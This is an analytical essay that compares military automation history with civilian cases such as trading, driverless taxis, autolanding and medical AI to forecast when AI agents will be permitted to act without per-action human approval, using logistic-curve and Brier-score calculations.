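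The wide range of tasks an agent can do can both speed up and slow down its gains in autonomy. A firm whose agent already sorts its invoices can let it pay them without buying anything new, whereas a navy cannot use an automatic gun to hunt submarines. But an agent's good record with invoices gives a hospital almost no evidence that it can handle prescriptions, while the gun's good record gives the navy some evidence of how it will perform in its next engagement.

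Testing is harder for agents than for weapons. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented practices and found eight assumptions behind them. For example, testers assume that they can bound what a system might do and that a result stays valid until someone changes the system. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. They choose their own sources and tools and keep memories between sessions, so an agent's behavior can drift from what was tested without any update. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission, if some testing continues after fielding.

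Test evidence for AI agents can expire quickly. To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 actions, a tester needs about 3,000 actions in a row without an error, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. At 100 actions a day, a clinic would need a month. If the developer updates the model every month and the clinic treats each update as a new product, the count starts again just as it finishes. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes the same problem in hospitals, where a tool may no longer exist in the same form by the time a clinical trial of it ends. An organisation that requires this kind of evidence may therefore wait longer for agents than armed forces waited for weapons, while one that requires none can start at once.

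An enemy can both slow and speed the adoption of automatic weapon functions. Jamming, hiding and decoys slow it by making the functions less reliable. Attacks that come faster than people can respond speed it by making it dangerous to wait for approval, as in ship defence. Both effects are weaker for a prescription agent, because few people try to trick it into misreading a blood test and waiting for approval is rarely dangerous in a clinic. Payment agents are closer to the military case because thieves will keep looking for ways to fool them.

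A programmer can restore deleted code and a bank can recover some payments, but nobody can reverse a fatal dose. If we consider only whether errors can be undone, the military rate of adoption is therefore too slow for coding and may be about right for prescriptions. Liability discourages fast adoption in both, so if we consider only liability, the military rate is probably too fast, as Sullivan's contrast with hospitals suggests.

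The number of organisations that can grant permission affects when the first one does so far more than when the typical one does. Suppose each organisation's wait is random, averaging 20 years, with the same chance of ending each year. Among ten armed forces, the first would give permission after about two years on average. Among 1,000 firms, the first would do so after about a week. In both groups, about half of the organisations would still be waiting after 14 years. Early examples of agents acting alone, such as Utah's prescription pilot, are therefore weak evidence of when the typical hospital will allow it.

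Civilians may also trust machines more readily than officers do. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified targets in an imaginary exercise, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education and found that the cadets over-relied on the advice less. The cadets were volunteers from one course who had never commanded troops, so this is only modest evidence that the military rate is a little too slow to predict how fast AI agents gain autonomy.

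### Does war lack what AI needs?

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology at Georgia Tech, gives a more basic reason to doubt the comparison. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that commercial AI works because of institutions that war destroys.

Lindsay's argument starts from economics. Machine learning makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in any missing information, such as what an image shows or which word comes next. A decision also needs data to predict from, and judgement about what to predict and which outcomes matter. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and both depend on institutions. Companies share technical standards, check the quality of their records, and have managers and courts to settle disagreements. In war, enemies hide and lie, events rarely repeat, and even people on the same side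 disagree about aims. Lindsay concludes that AI's success in commerce is a poor guide to how it will perform in combat.

Lindsay takes his main historical evidence from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel and published his objections in 1985. He argued that designers could not know what the missiles and decoys would look like, because the enemy could change them on the day of the attack, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and a war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Parnas doubted that 20 more years of research would help, and Lindsay calls even that view too optimistic.

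Lindsay then goes through eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, which Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell set out in 2017, and finds that war meets almost none of them. He treats war as a whole, though, and the conditions were written for single tasks. One plausible scoring of three tasks gives a different picture:

| Condition | Last-second ship defence | Paying an invoice | Changing a prescription |
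|---|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Many past examples | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Yes | Partly | No |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Yes | No | No |
| Some tolerance for error | Partly | Partly | No |
| Task changes slowly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| No physical skill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

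Ship defence and invoices each meet five conditions fully, while prescriptions meet three. One could dispute several of these scores, but many would have to change to put both civilian tasks above the military one. This is compatible with Lindsay's own explanation, in which automation should succeed wherever a task is highly institutionalised, meaning that rules and routines make it regular. He names logistics, administration and intelligence analysis as the best military candidates. The later growth of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, fits that forecast. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

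The eight conditions are also dated, because Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were writing in 2017 about systems that learn one task from labelled examples. General-purpose models can attempt a task without thousands of past cases, and they handle long chains of reasoning much better than anything available then. That weakens Lindsay's point about data, in war as well as in business. His point about judgement holds up better, because a model that can read any medical record still cannot decide how much risk a patient should accept.

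Lindsay's argument suggests that combat is a poor reference class for payments, and that a forecast for payments based on the military's slowest cases would be too slow. The argument gives much less reason to distinguish ship defence from an automated bank.

### Do high-stakes uses always spread slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think adoption is slow because the stakes are high. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing a method, building a product with it, and getting people to use the product. Each step has its own speed limit, and the limits are tightest where errors have serious consequences. They predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

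"AI as Normal Technology" gives three pieces of evidence that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. The first is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical models that were decades old, and none used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The second is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" something the doctor had already noticed. The third is self-driving cars. A game-playing program can improve by playing millions of games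 against itself in hours, but cars had to improve on real roads, where safety limited each step, and that took more than two decades.

The essay also separates how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The sepsis tool is weaker support for their argument than it looks. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017 without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. A tool with serious faults was able to spread widely in a high-stakes field because it only alerted doctors, who still made the decision. The case is therefore better evidence that AI is slow to get permission to act on its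 own than that it is slow to be adopted.

#### The replies

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that AI is already spreading quickly through the professions, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A commenter on his reply, which appeared on the AI Futures Project blog, pointed out that the study had surveyed only doctors who already used language models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. That share has probably grown since, but doctors who ask for a second opinion still make the decision themselves.

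Another reader of Alexander's reply suggested a better measure, the time between capable agents existing and agents controlling real processes. He added that he still has to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved began using email. His measure is close to the delay in permission, and neither side has published figures for it.

Some critics accept the essay's claim that AI spreads slowly but dispute other parts of it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) grants that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but argues that the essay understates how far AI could transform human life. The journalist Derek Thompson also accepts that the economic effects will be slow, but he fears misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation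 to adopt anything. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a bank needs nobody's approval, so records of what military or civilian organisations permit cannot forecast harmful use.

Ethan Zuckerman, whom Henry Farrell quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, worries that calling AI "normal" implies that it behaves as understandably as earlier technologies. If it does not, early users could trust agents too soon, and one surprising failure could then delay permission for more autonomy by years. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. Self-improvement is a less distant possibility than it was in 2025, because AI companies now use agents for much of their own research.

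Coding agents do not refute the essay, because it predicted slow adoption only for high-consequence tasks, and most coding errors are easy to fix. A real test would be a high-stakes task that people have fully automated, and four civilian technologies come close to providing one.

### Four civilian histories

#### Automatic landing

A British government unit began work on automatic landing in the late 1940s, after wartime bombers had returned to airfields covered in fog. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers. By the early 1970s regulators were letting Tridents land in fog so thick that their pilots could barely see the runway.

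Six decades later, pilots rarely use automatic landing. MiGFlug's *Landing Blind* quotes the airline pilot Patrick Smith, who says that fewer than one percent of landings are automatic. During these landings, the pilots keep their hands on the controls, ready to take over. *ENR 5.7*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes pilots responsible for deciding whether a runway is safe for automatic landing. The FAA checks only runways with published approaches for very poor visibility.

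Large airliners commonly have automatic landing equipment, so a count of systems would show adoption near its ceiling. The share of landings that use it stays tiny because pilots need it only in bad weather. In clear weather it saves nothing, since two pilots are on board anyway. In the formula for the ceiling, K = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, automatic landing has a high p in fog, but the w for fog is very small.

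Pilots also found a substitute for automatic landing. *Closing in* (Weisberger, 2006) reports that aircraft had been able to land in the worst visibility for more than three decades, but until recently only if certified for automatic landing. Head-up displays, which project guidance onto the pilot's view, let some crews fly these approaches by hand. Like fibre-optic cables on Ukrainian drones, the displays were a cheaper tool that met the need and kept a person in control.

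Automation has gone further in small aircraft. In 2020 Garmin introduced a system that lands the aircraft automatically if the pilot collapses, and passengers can start it with a button. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a small turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado and its two pilots let the system complete the landing. When a pilot collapses, there may be no one else aboard who can fly, so waiting for a pilot's approval would be pointless.

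#### Algorithmic trading

US regulators never approved trading algorithms one by one. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules for electronic trading venues, and a 2005 rule gave special protection to price quotes that computers could act on immediately. The consulting firm TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, grew from 21% of US share trading in 2005 to 61% in 2009, then fell to 51% in 2012. Most later estimates have stayed around half.

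With a ceiling of 100%, the 2005 and 2009 figures give a growth rate r of 0.44 a year, which means it takes about 10 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. With a more realistic ceiling of 65%, it takes about five years. Neither curve can reproduce the fall after 2009.

In high-speed automated trading, people set limits rather than approve each trade, because approval would take thousands of times longer than the opportunity lasts. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor write that automated trading is thought to have played a part, and that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp move. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Later that year, the SEC required brokers to run automatic checks that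 block faulty orders.

The checks did not prevent a large loss at Knight Capital in August 2012, when its software made trades that cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. An engineer had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss and soon had to merge with a rival. High-frequency trading's share of the market barely changed afterward. As of 2026, people still supervise trading through limits and pauses rather than by approving each trade, much as a ship's crew supervises an automatic gun.

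#### Driverless taxis

In October 2020, fifteen years after Stanford won the DARPA desert race, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. In August 2023 California regulators let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours.

Cruise kept that permission for less than three months. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permit but did not ban driverless taxis, and Waymo kept operating. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), engineering professor Missy Cummings argued that organisations overlook the work of maintaining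 and updating AI in safety-critical systems, and used Cruise's expansion in San Francisco as an example.

Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 400,000 in February 2026. Its weekly rides therefore doubled about every seven months, an r of 1.2 a year. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Waymo's 400,000 rides a week are still under 1% of American ride-hailing, given that Lyft, the smaller of the two big US ride-hailing companies, handled about 16 million a week in 2024 with between a quarter and a third of the market. In Waymo's San Francisco service area, however, the data firm YipitData estimated that the company had about a quarter of bookings by spring 2025, less than two years after the state's decision. Waymo's national share depends on how fast it can build cars and win permission in each new city.

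Waymo cars turn and stop without a person's approval. A car can send a question to remote staff when it encounters a confusing situation, but Waymo says the staff do not drive it. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, attributes the long delay in developing self-driving cars to unusual situations that were too varied for developers to prepare for.

#### AI medical devices

The FDA's list of AI devices begins in 1995, with software that rechecked cervical smears. City Journal reports that the number of approved clinical AI systems grew from roughly 40 a decade ago to more than 1,200 now, a continuously compounded rate of about 34% a year, or a doubling every two years. Like the weapons catalogues, this count has no denominator and mixes products hospitals use daily with products they never bought.

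Most of the 1,200 authorised devices help doctors read scans. The first to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It was authorised in April 2018, after a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. Kevin Wu and colleagues later searched a large set of US insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for this kind of screening up to mid-2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most should have their eyes checked every year or two. The insurance data do not cover everyone, but the share of screenings done this way was clearly far below 1% five years after approval.

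Doctors have adopted advisory tools much faster. *The deployment has already happened* (2026), a newsletter that repeats industry figures, says that two thirds of hospitals using Epic's records system now have "ambient" tools, which listen to a consultation and draft notes for the doctor to sign. Zuckerman reports in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic uses over 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than before, so the software has not yet replaced the people who check it.

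Stanford Medicine notes that US health care has no single process for approving AI. The FDA reviews some algorithms that diagnose or treat disease, but many tools that support clinical decisions fall outside its authority. By 2026, Utah's prescription pilot was the main exception to the need for a doctor's approval.

#### Rates and ceilings side by side

| Function | Share of uses the machine carries out | Speed |
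|---|---|---|
| Steering bombs (US-led air campaigns) | 68% in 2003, later probably above 95% | 10 to 90% in 13–19 years |
| Landing airliners | Under 1% | Flat after 60 years |
| High-frequency share trading | 61% in 2009, about half since | 10 to 90% in 5–10 years |
| Driving taxis | Well under 1% of US ride-hailing | Doubling every 7 months |
| Diabetic eye screening | Far below 1% in 2023 | No usable series |
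| Running a coding agent's commands | 49.5% of users had a standing rule in 2026 | 10 to 90% in 1–2 years |

The shares measure different things, and the last row counts people rather than actions. Even so, the civilian ceilings differ as much as the military ones. Among functions whose rise can be measured, speeds differ by a factor of ten or more. Trading, a civilian function, is much closer in speed to guided bombs than to coding agents.

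### Do checking and undoing explain the order?

If a function's military use does not determine how quickly it is automated, the ease of checking its results and undoing its errors might. Users who can check results quickly can learn how far to trust the machine, and those who can reverse its mistakes lose little while they learn. The table sorts ten functions by these two features.

| Function | Easy to check? | Easy to undo? | How far the machine acts without approval |
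|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's commands | Yes | Mostly | Widely |
| High-frequency trading | Yes | Partly | Almost always |
| Diabetic eye screening | Slowly | Mostly, with a second check | Rarely |
| Changing prescriptions | Slowly | No | Pilots only |
| Vehicle protection | Yes | No | Yes, after a 40-year US delay |
| Choosing targets on land | Often not | No | Trials |
| Last-second ship defence | Yes | No | Yes, from the start |
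| Steering bombs | Yes | No | Almost always |
| Driving taxis | Yes | No | Always, in a few cities |
| Landing airliners | Yes | No | Rarely |

The first six rows roughly fit the pattern that people let a machine act where they can check and undo its work, and mostly refuse where they can do neither. Dividing the functions into military and civilian fits less well, because it would group trading with prescriptions, and ship defence with choosing targets on land. Four functions are exceptions to the first pattern. People let machines defend ships, steer bombs and drive taxis although nobody can undo a mistake, and pilots seldom let a machine land an airliner although machines have done so safely for decades.

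Automated bomb steering is the easiest case to explain. A person has already accepted an irreversible outcome by choosing the target, and the machine mostly reduces how far the bomb misses it.

What an authority loses by waiting for a person, D in the earlier rule D > sE, explains two more cases. A ship that waits for approval may sink, and a taxi that needs approval at every turn needs a driver, whose wage is a large part of the cost of the ride. Automatic landing is the reverse case, because the pilots are already in the cockpit and letting the machine land saves nothing. Trading belongs in this group as well as the first, since waiting for a person's approval would destroy the profit.

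Driverless taxis also show that a regulator can accept a known error rate instead of checking each trip. Nobody can undo a crash, but a company that drives millions of miles can measure how often its cars crash and compare that rate with human drivers'. This requires many similar cases and a clear measure of failure. Renewing a common prescription may meet both conditions, while setting a new dose for a patient with several illnesses probably meets neither. Navies had very few real attacks to learn from, and they permitted automated ship defence on much weaker evidence because they had no time to do otherwise.

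How easily people can check an action, how easily they can undo it and how much harm waiting does together explain nearly all the cases, but with three features and only ten cases, the fit could easily be luck. The scorer also knew the outcomes. A stricter test would be to score new functions, such as automatic train control or insulin pumps, before looking up how far people trusted them.

The closest precedent therefore depends on the agent's task. Coding resembles none of the older cases well, because its errors do so much less damage. Routine payments look most like automated trading, because feedback is quick, mistakes can be partly reversed, the firm bears its own losses, and limits take the place of approvals. Renewing prescriptions is closer to automated eye screening today, but could come to resemble driverless taxis if regulators accept a measured error rate. Controlling power stations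 or chemical plants may be most like automatic landing, because an operator will be on duty anyway and letting the agent act alone would save little.

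## What forecast does the military record give, and how well does it do when tested?

A forecast is only useful if someone can later score it. A good example is a question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel of experts, which asks when self-driving cars will make up 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A similar question for AI agents is in what year half of the prescription renewals they prepare in the United States will reach a pharmacy without a clinician approving each one. Renewals are a suitable test because a wrong dose can kill, renewals are easy to count, and Utah has begun to allow them without individual approval.

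The question counts renewals instead of agents because one agent can have several levels of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 deployed agents, grades autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches. A single product can run at L1 in ordinary chat and between L3 and L5 on long research tasks. The question also needs a minimum volume, say a million agent-prepared renewals a year. Otherwise one start-up that handles a few thousand could push the share above half.

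Approval is harder to define. If clinicians approve every renewal without reading it, the agent has more autonomy than the clinic's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about banks and lists evidence that would reveal it, such as how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals that testers plant. A scorer could publish two shares, one based on the written rules and one that excludes approvals from clinics whose staff miss most planted errors.

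### One starting point, several histories

Nobody publishes the current share for renewals, so suppose it is 10% at the end of 2026. In the logistic formula, ln(A / (K − A)) rises by r every year, and r equals 4.394 divided by the 10-to-90 time. With a ceiling of 100%, the starting value is ln(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.197.

- With the 16.5 years fitted to guided bombs, r is 0.266. Three years add 0.799, which gives −1.398, or a share of 20%.
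- With the two years suggested by coding agents, r is 2.197. Three years add 6.592, which gives 4.394, or a share of 99%.

The internet falls between these two cases. *The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) estimates that the internet took an average of 16.1 years to go from 1% to 99% of its final level within a country, compared with about 60 years for electrification and 100 for steam power. On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% takes 48% as long as going from 1% to 99%, so the equivalent 10-to-90 times are about 8, 29 and 48 years.

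The table shows the same calculation with an assumed ceiling of 30%. This ceiling represents a future in which regulators let agents act alone only for a few low-risk medicines, much as navies allowed automatic fire only against certain targets.

| 10-to-90 time | Ceiling | Share at end of 2029 | Share at end of 2036 | Half reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 years (guided bombs) | 100% | 20% | 61% | Early 2035 |
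| 7.7 years (internet) | 100% | 38% | 97% | Late 2030 |
| 2 years (coding agents) | 100% | 99% | 100% | End of 2027 |
| 16.5 years | 30% | 16% | 26% | Never |
| 2 years | 30% | 30% | 30% | Never |

The lower ceiling reduces the 2029 figure by only four points at the military rate but by 69 points at the coding rate, because fast adoption reaches the ceiling within the forecast period. Whether the question about half of renewals has an answer also depends on the ceiling.

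The starting share also matters, especially at the slower military rate. If the share is now 1% instead of 10% and the ceiling is 100%, the halfway date moves nine years later, to 2044, at the military rate and about one year later, to early 2029, at the coding rate.

### How few cases lie behind the rates

*Six Decades of Guided Munitions*, a briefing by Watts (2006), counts more than 53,600 guided weapons in four American-led wars between 1991 and 2003. The 16.5-year fit has only four data points, though, all from campaigns that the same air force dominated. The thousands of bombs within one campaign are not independent cases, because the same commanders chose them from the same stocks.

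Several other sources support the fit. *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter*, a Norwegian defence study, puts the guided share in 1991 at 7–8%, and Defense Update's *Precision Strike Weapons* puts it at about 66% of American munitions in 2003. A logistic curve through 7% and 66% takes 16.2 years to rise from 10% to 90%. But the British share in 2003 was up to 85%, so even close allies in the same war had adopted guided munitions to different degrees.

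One official count implies a much faster spread. Air Force Magazine reports that Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's top weapons official, said in a 1996 speech that only 2% of the weapons used in the 1991 air war were guided, compared with more than 90% of those US forces used in Bosnia. Those figures imply a 10-to-90 time of less than three years. Bosnia was a small and unusual campaign, and Kaminski may have counted differently from everyone else. But a forecaster who had found only his speech would have concluded that military automation spreads almost as fast as permission for coding agents.

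#### A larger military class

*A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) addresses the problem of the small sample. For almost every state, it records when the state adopted each of 29 arms technologies, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, and which ones it had not adopted. The data set therefore provides the denominator that the catalogues of autonomous weapons lack.

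Their five plotted examples follow S-curves with different slopes and ceilings. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle, and after its victories of 1864 and 1866 other states adopted the rifle so quickly that only a few lacked it by 1870. Recoilless artillery, early tanks and first-generation jet fighters had not reached every state 50 years after they appeared. Hariri and Wingender think cost was one reason, since some small states preferred to rely on allies or remoteness.

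The dataset provides little evidence about autonomy, though. Only one of the 29 technologies, the armed drone, is uncrewed, and its adoption curve is still at an early stage. The dataset leaves out naval weapons and missile defence, which include most of the systems that fire automatically. It also records whether a state has a weapon, but not how the state uses it.

Hariri and Wingender show why a military rate might be too fast for hospitals, which have competitors but don't face invasion. Taken separately, being at war within ten years of a weapon's invention and having a neighbour that adopted it were each associated with adoption several years sooner. Of five factors, only these two remained significant when the researchers compared each country with itself.

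Small samples are normal in studies of why some products spread faster than others. According to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), earlier studies used about 10 to 30 cases because adoption data are hard to collect. The 2017 study itself used 18.

#### Five cases of permission

The public record gives five usable military cases for permission itself: last-second ship defence, American vehicle protection, the Harpy's automatic mode against targets other than air defences, automatic fire by the Super aEgis II sentry gun, and the Brimstone missile's target search in Afghanistan. Only ship defence is known to have been permitted within four years of the weapon being ready, which gives a base rate of one in five.

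A standard 95% interval for one success in five cases is 0.5% to 72%. It depends on the cases being independent and fairly chosen, and neither is certain because the sources mostly describe controversial weapons. Using the Soviet army instead of the American one for vehicle protection would raise the count to two in five, since the Soviet Union fielded such a system in 1978.

### Mixing the classes

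A forecaster who cannot choose between two classes can use both:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each class gives for the same event, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests this method as one of its instructions to AI forecasters, which are told to weight each class by how informative it is about the case.

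The example forecast is whether at least half of agent-prepared prescription renewals will go out without individual approval in 2030, about four years from now. The military permission cases give a probability of P₁ = 0.2. The coding class has only one case, where permission came quickly, so P₂ has to be a judgement, say 0.9. Prescriptions are more like weapons than code in how hard they are to check and undo, which is a reason to give the military class most of the weight.

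| Weight on military class | Weight on coding class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% |

The middle row gives a forecast of about one in three. More than half of that figure comes from the coding class, which has only a fifth of the weight, so the result depends heavily on a single case from one kind of work. No calculation can remove that dependence, but stating the weights makes it visible and lets readers who disagree substitute their own.

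The formula should combine probabilities, not curves. Averaging the 20% and 99% shares for 2029 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 36%, which matches neither class's forecast. A more accurate forecast is an 80% chance of a share near 20% and a 20% chance of a share near 99%.

### Building, buying and permission

The delay between the first idea for an automatic weapon function and its routine use has three parts. Engineers have to build something that works, armed forces have to buy it and learn to use it, and someone has to permit it to act. These parts apply to software to different degrees.

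The military record on **building** carries over least to AI agents. Satellite-guided bombs were first used in combat 26 years after the Pentagon merged its navigation projects, largely because the system needed satellites in orbit. Agents run on computers and networks that already exist, and one general-purpose model can attempt thousands of tasks. The remaining work is making an agent reliable enough for a particular task.

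The delays from **buying** partly carry over to AI agents. A clinic has no aircraft to replace, but it does have to connect the agent to its records and train its staff. *Engines of Power* (2021) argues that general-purpose technologies spread with an especially long lag because they require complementary inventions, reorganisation and new skills. Computers and hearing aids contained semiconductors within a decade of the transistor's invention. Telecommunications took much longer to adopt them, although the hope of improving it had largely inspired the transistor research.

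Military buying isn't always slower than civilian buying. The Royal Navy first ordered copper sheathing for the hulls of large warships in 1779 and had covered the whole fleet by 1786. Among merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London, 3% had copper sheathing in 1786 and 18% in 1816, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about 67 years. Hariri and Wingender explain that a military decision usually belongs to one organisation that wants standard equipment, while civilian adoption depends on many separate firms and households. American health care looks more like the merchant fleet because its adoption decisions are also spread across many organisations.

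**Permission** probably carries over most from weapons to AI agents, because it depends on who is responsible for errors rather than on the hardware. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs whose coding agents are able to act without confirmation. By default, they can edit files freely inside the user's project but must ask before writing elsewhere or submitting a job. The developers have not moved any class of action to full "autopilot". The Altius drone has the same gap between what the system can do and what it is allowed to do, but these agents need no factory and cost almost nothing to copy.

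*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) finds a similar gap across occupations, with adoption lower than the share of test scenarios that agents can carry out correctly. Habit, cost or ignorance could explain part of that gap, so it is an upper limit on what the lack of permission explains.

This split shows a problem with the 16.5-year figure, which mostly measures time spent on buying, and software shortens that time. The part of the delay most likely to carry over to AI agents has been measured in five cases, with no curve fitted to them.

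### Testing the forecast backwards

Suppose a forecaster had fixed the military class at the end of 2022, before coding agents were widely used, and had predicted two outcomes for the end of 2026.

If 1% of active software projects used a coding agent at the end of 2022, which is a generous assumption, the military rate gives just under 3% four years later. The real figure is about a quarter of active projects on GitHub, according to repository studies that *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites. The forecast was too low by a factor of about nine. Growth from 1% to 25% in four years implies a 10-to-90 time of five years, and most of the rise came late. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, agents were still "not yet mainstream".

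The forecast for permission did no better. Using the military base rate, the forecaster would have given a 20% chance that most use of a leading coding agent would run without a person approving each action. By August 2026, software review had replaced a person's approval as the default for most individual users of Claude Code. Nobody has published the share of actions that run without a person's approval, but for those users it is very probably more than half.

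In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of a sample of business conversations with its model as automation. Using this figure would make the forecast's failure look even worse, but *Burning the Bridge* (2026) points out that it is a share of conversations among selected users, so it cannot stand for the share of a country's tasks that people delegate to agents. The figure also does not show whether anyone approved the results.

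The military record gives the same 20% chance that half of agent-prepared prescription renewals would go out without approval. By late 2026 the public record contains little beyond Utah's pilot, far short of a million renewals a year. The military forecast favored the right outcome this time, but so did anyone who expected very little to happen in four years.

The Brier score makes the comparison exact. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better.

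| Forecaster | Coding agents | Renewals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military class for both | 20% | 20% | 0.34 |
| Even odds for both | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Fast software for both | 90% | 90% | 0.41 |
| Fast for coding, military for renewals | 90% | 20% | 0.03 |

Forecasts from the military reference class did worse than a coin toss, and forecasts that assumed fast adoption everywhere did even worse. Choosing a reference class to match each task did far better, but this is partly hindsight, because nobody in 2022 had a record of coding agents from which to get the 90% figure. Both test questions also came from cases with known outcomes. Two outcomes are too few to rank the methods, but they show that the military rate fails badly as a general forecast for AI agents.

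### What published forecasts assume

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few studies with formal or quantitative models specific to the spread of AI. Four sets of numbers from 2025 and 2026 are still close enough to the question for comparison.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, assumes that AI performed 10% of the work within its reach in mid-2026 and that this share follows a logistic curve to 20%, 40% or 60% at the start of 2030, depending on the scenario. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) also starts at 10% and compares a slow and a fast path to the same endpoint. On the fast path, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%, because retraining programmes cannot keep up.

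*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) sets a growth rate for agents between two outside figures. The lower one comes from nine years of surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey on companies' use of AI in general. The upper one is a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will contain agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reports a forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made before November 2025. The panel expected AI to assist 4% of American working hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

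The times in this table follow from those figures, with a ceiling of 100%.

| Forecast | What spreads | 10-to-90 time | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Use of AI for work within its reach | 19, 8.6 or 5.9 years | Assumed shares for 2030 |
| Levy Yeyati | Automation of tasks that AI will eventually do | 14.6 or 4.4 years | Two speeds chosen for comparison |
| *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* | Agentic AI | 5.2 years | A value between two outside figures |
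| Expert panel | Working hours that AI assists | About 13 years | Experts' judgement |

None of these forecasts takes a rate from weapons, and they make little use of history. Korinek and colleagues cite research on hybrid corn and other older technologies as evidence that adoption used to be much slower, but they assume their 2030 values. The fit to McKinsey's surveys is the clearest use of a past rate, and it gives 17.6 years for corporate AI as a whole, close to the 16.5 for guided bombs. Large organisations may need about that long to adopt a complicated technology. The match could also be a coincidence, since the fit has nine data points and explains only 70% of their variation.

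All four forecasts are about use, not permission. The closest measure of permission is the fraction of AI's work that replaces workers instead of assisting them, which Korinek and colleagues set at 50%, 75% or 90%. These values are also assumptions, and they stay constant in each scenario. The fraction also differs somewhat from permission, because an agent can replace the person who wrote the invoices while a manager still signs each payment.

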